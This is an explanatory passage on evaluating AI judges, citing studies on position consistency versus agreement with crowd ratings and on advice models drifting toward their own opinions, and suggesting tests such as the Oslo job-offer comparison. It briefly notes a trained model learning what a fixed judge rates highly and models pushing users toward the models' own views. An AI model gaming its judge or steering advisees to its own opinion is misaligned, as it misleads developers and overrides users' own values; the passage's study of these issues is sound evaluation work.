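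*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) compared AI judges with crowd ratings of how good arguments were. Each judge saw every pair of arguments in both orders. A small judge chose the same winner both times in about two thirds of pairs, and agreed with the crowd on 78.5% of those. A judge almost eight times as large was consistent in 89% of pairs, but agreed with the crowd on about the same share of them. A developer who used consistency as a sign of accuracy would have overestimated the improvement.

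The small judge was also the model being trained, so training changed the judge too. A separate, fixed judge avoids this, but the model can still learn what that judge rates highly. So developers would need to keep testing the judge on the latest model's replies, with new people each time.

A judge may also mistake its own opinion for the advisee's. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested six models on questions with no agreed answer. In some versions the user wanted help thinking through someone else's decision, and in others the user wanted advice on their own. Each version stated which way the user was leaning. When users asked for advice, all six models moved towards their own opinions, though by very different amounts.

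A judge that predicts what Leila would endorse might also substitute its own view for hers. To check, a developer could describe two people with the same savings and the same job offer in Oslo. One has wanted to live abroad since she was 20, and the other has promised to help bring up her sister's children. If the judge predicts with equal confidence that both would endorse moving, its prediction probably reflects its own view. For a harder test, the developer could recruit real people facing such choices, give them good information and time to think, and count how often the judge had predicted their decisions.
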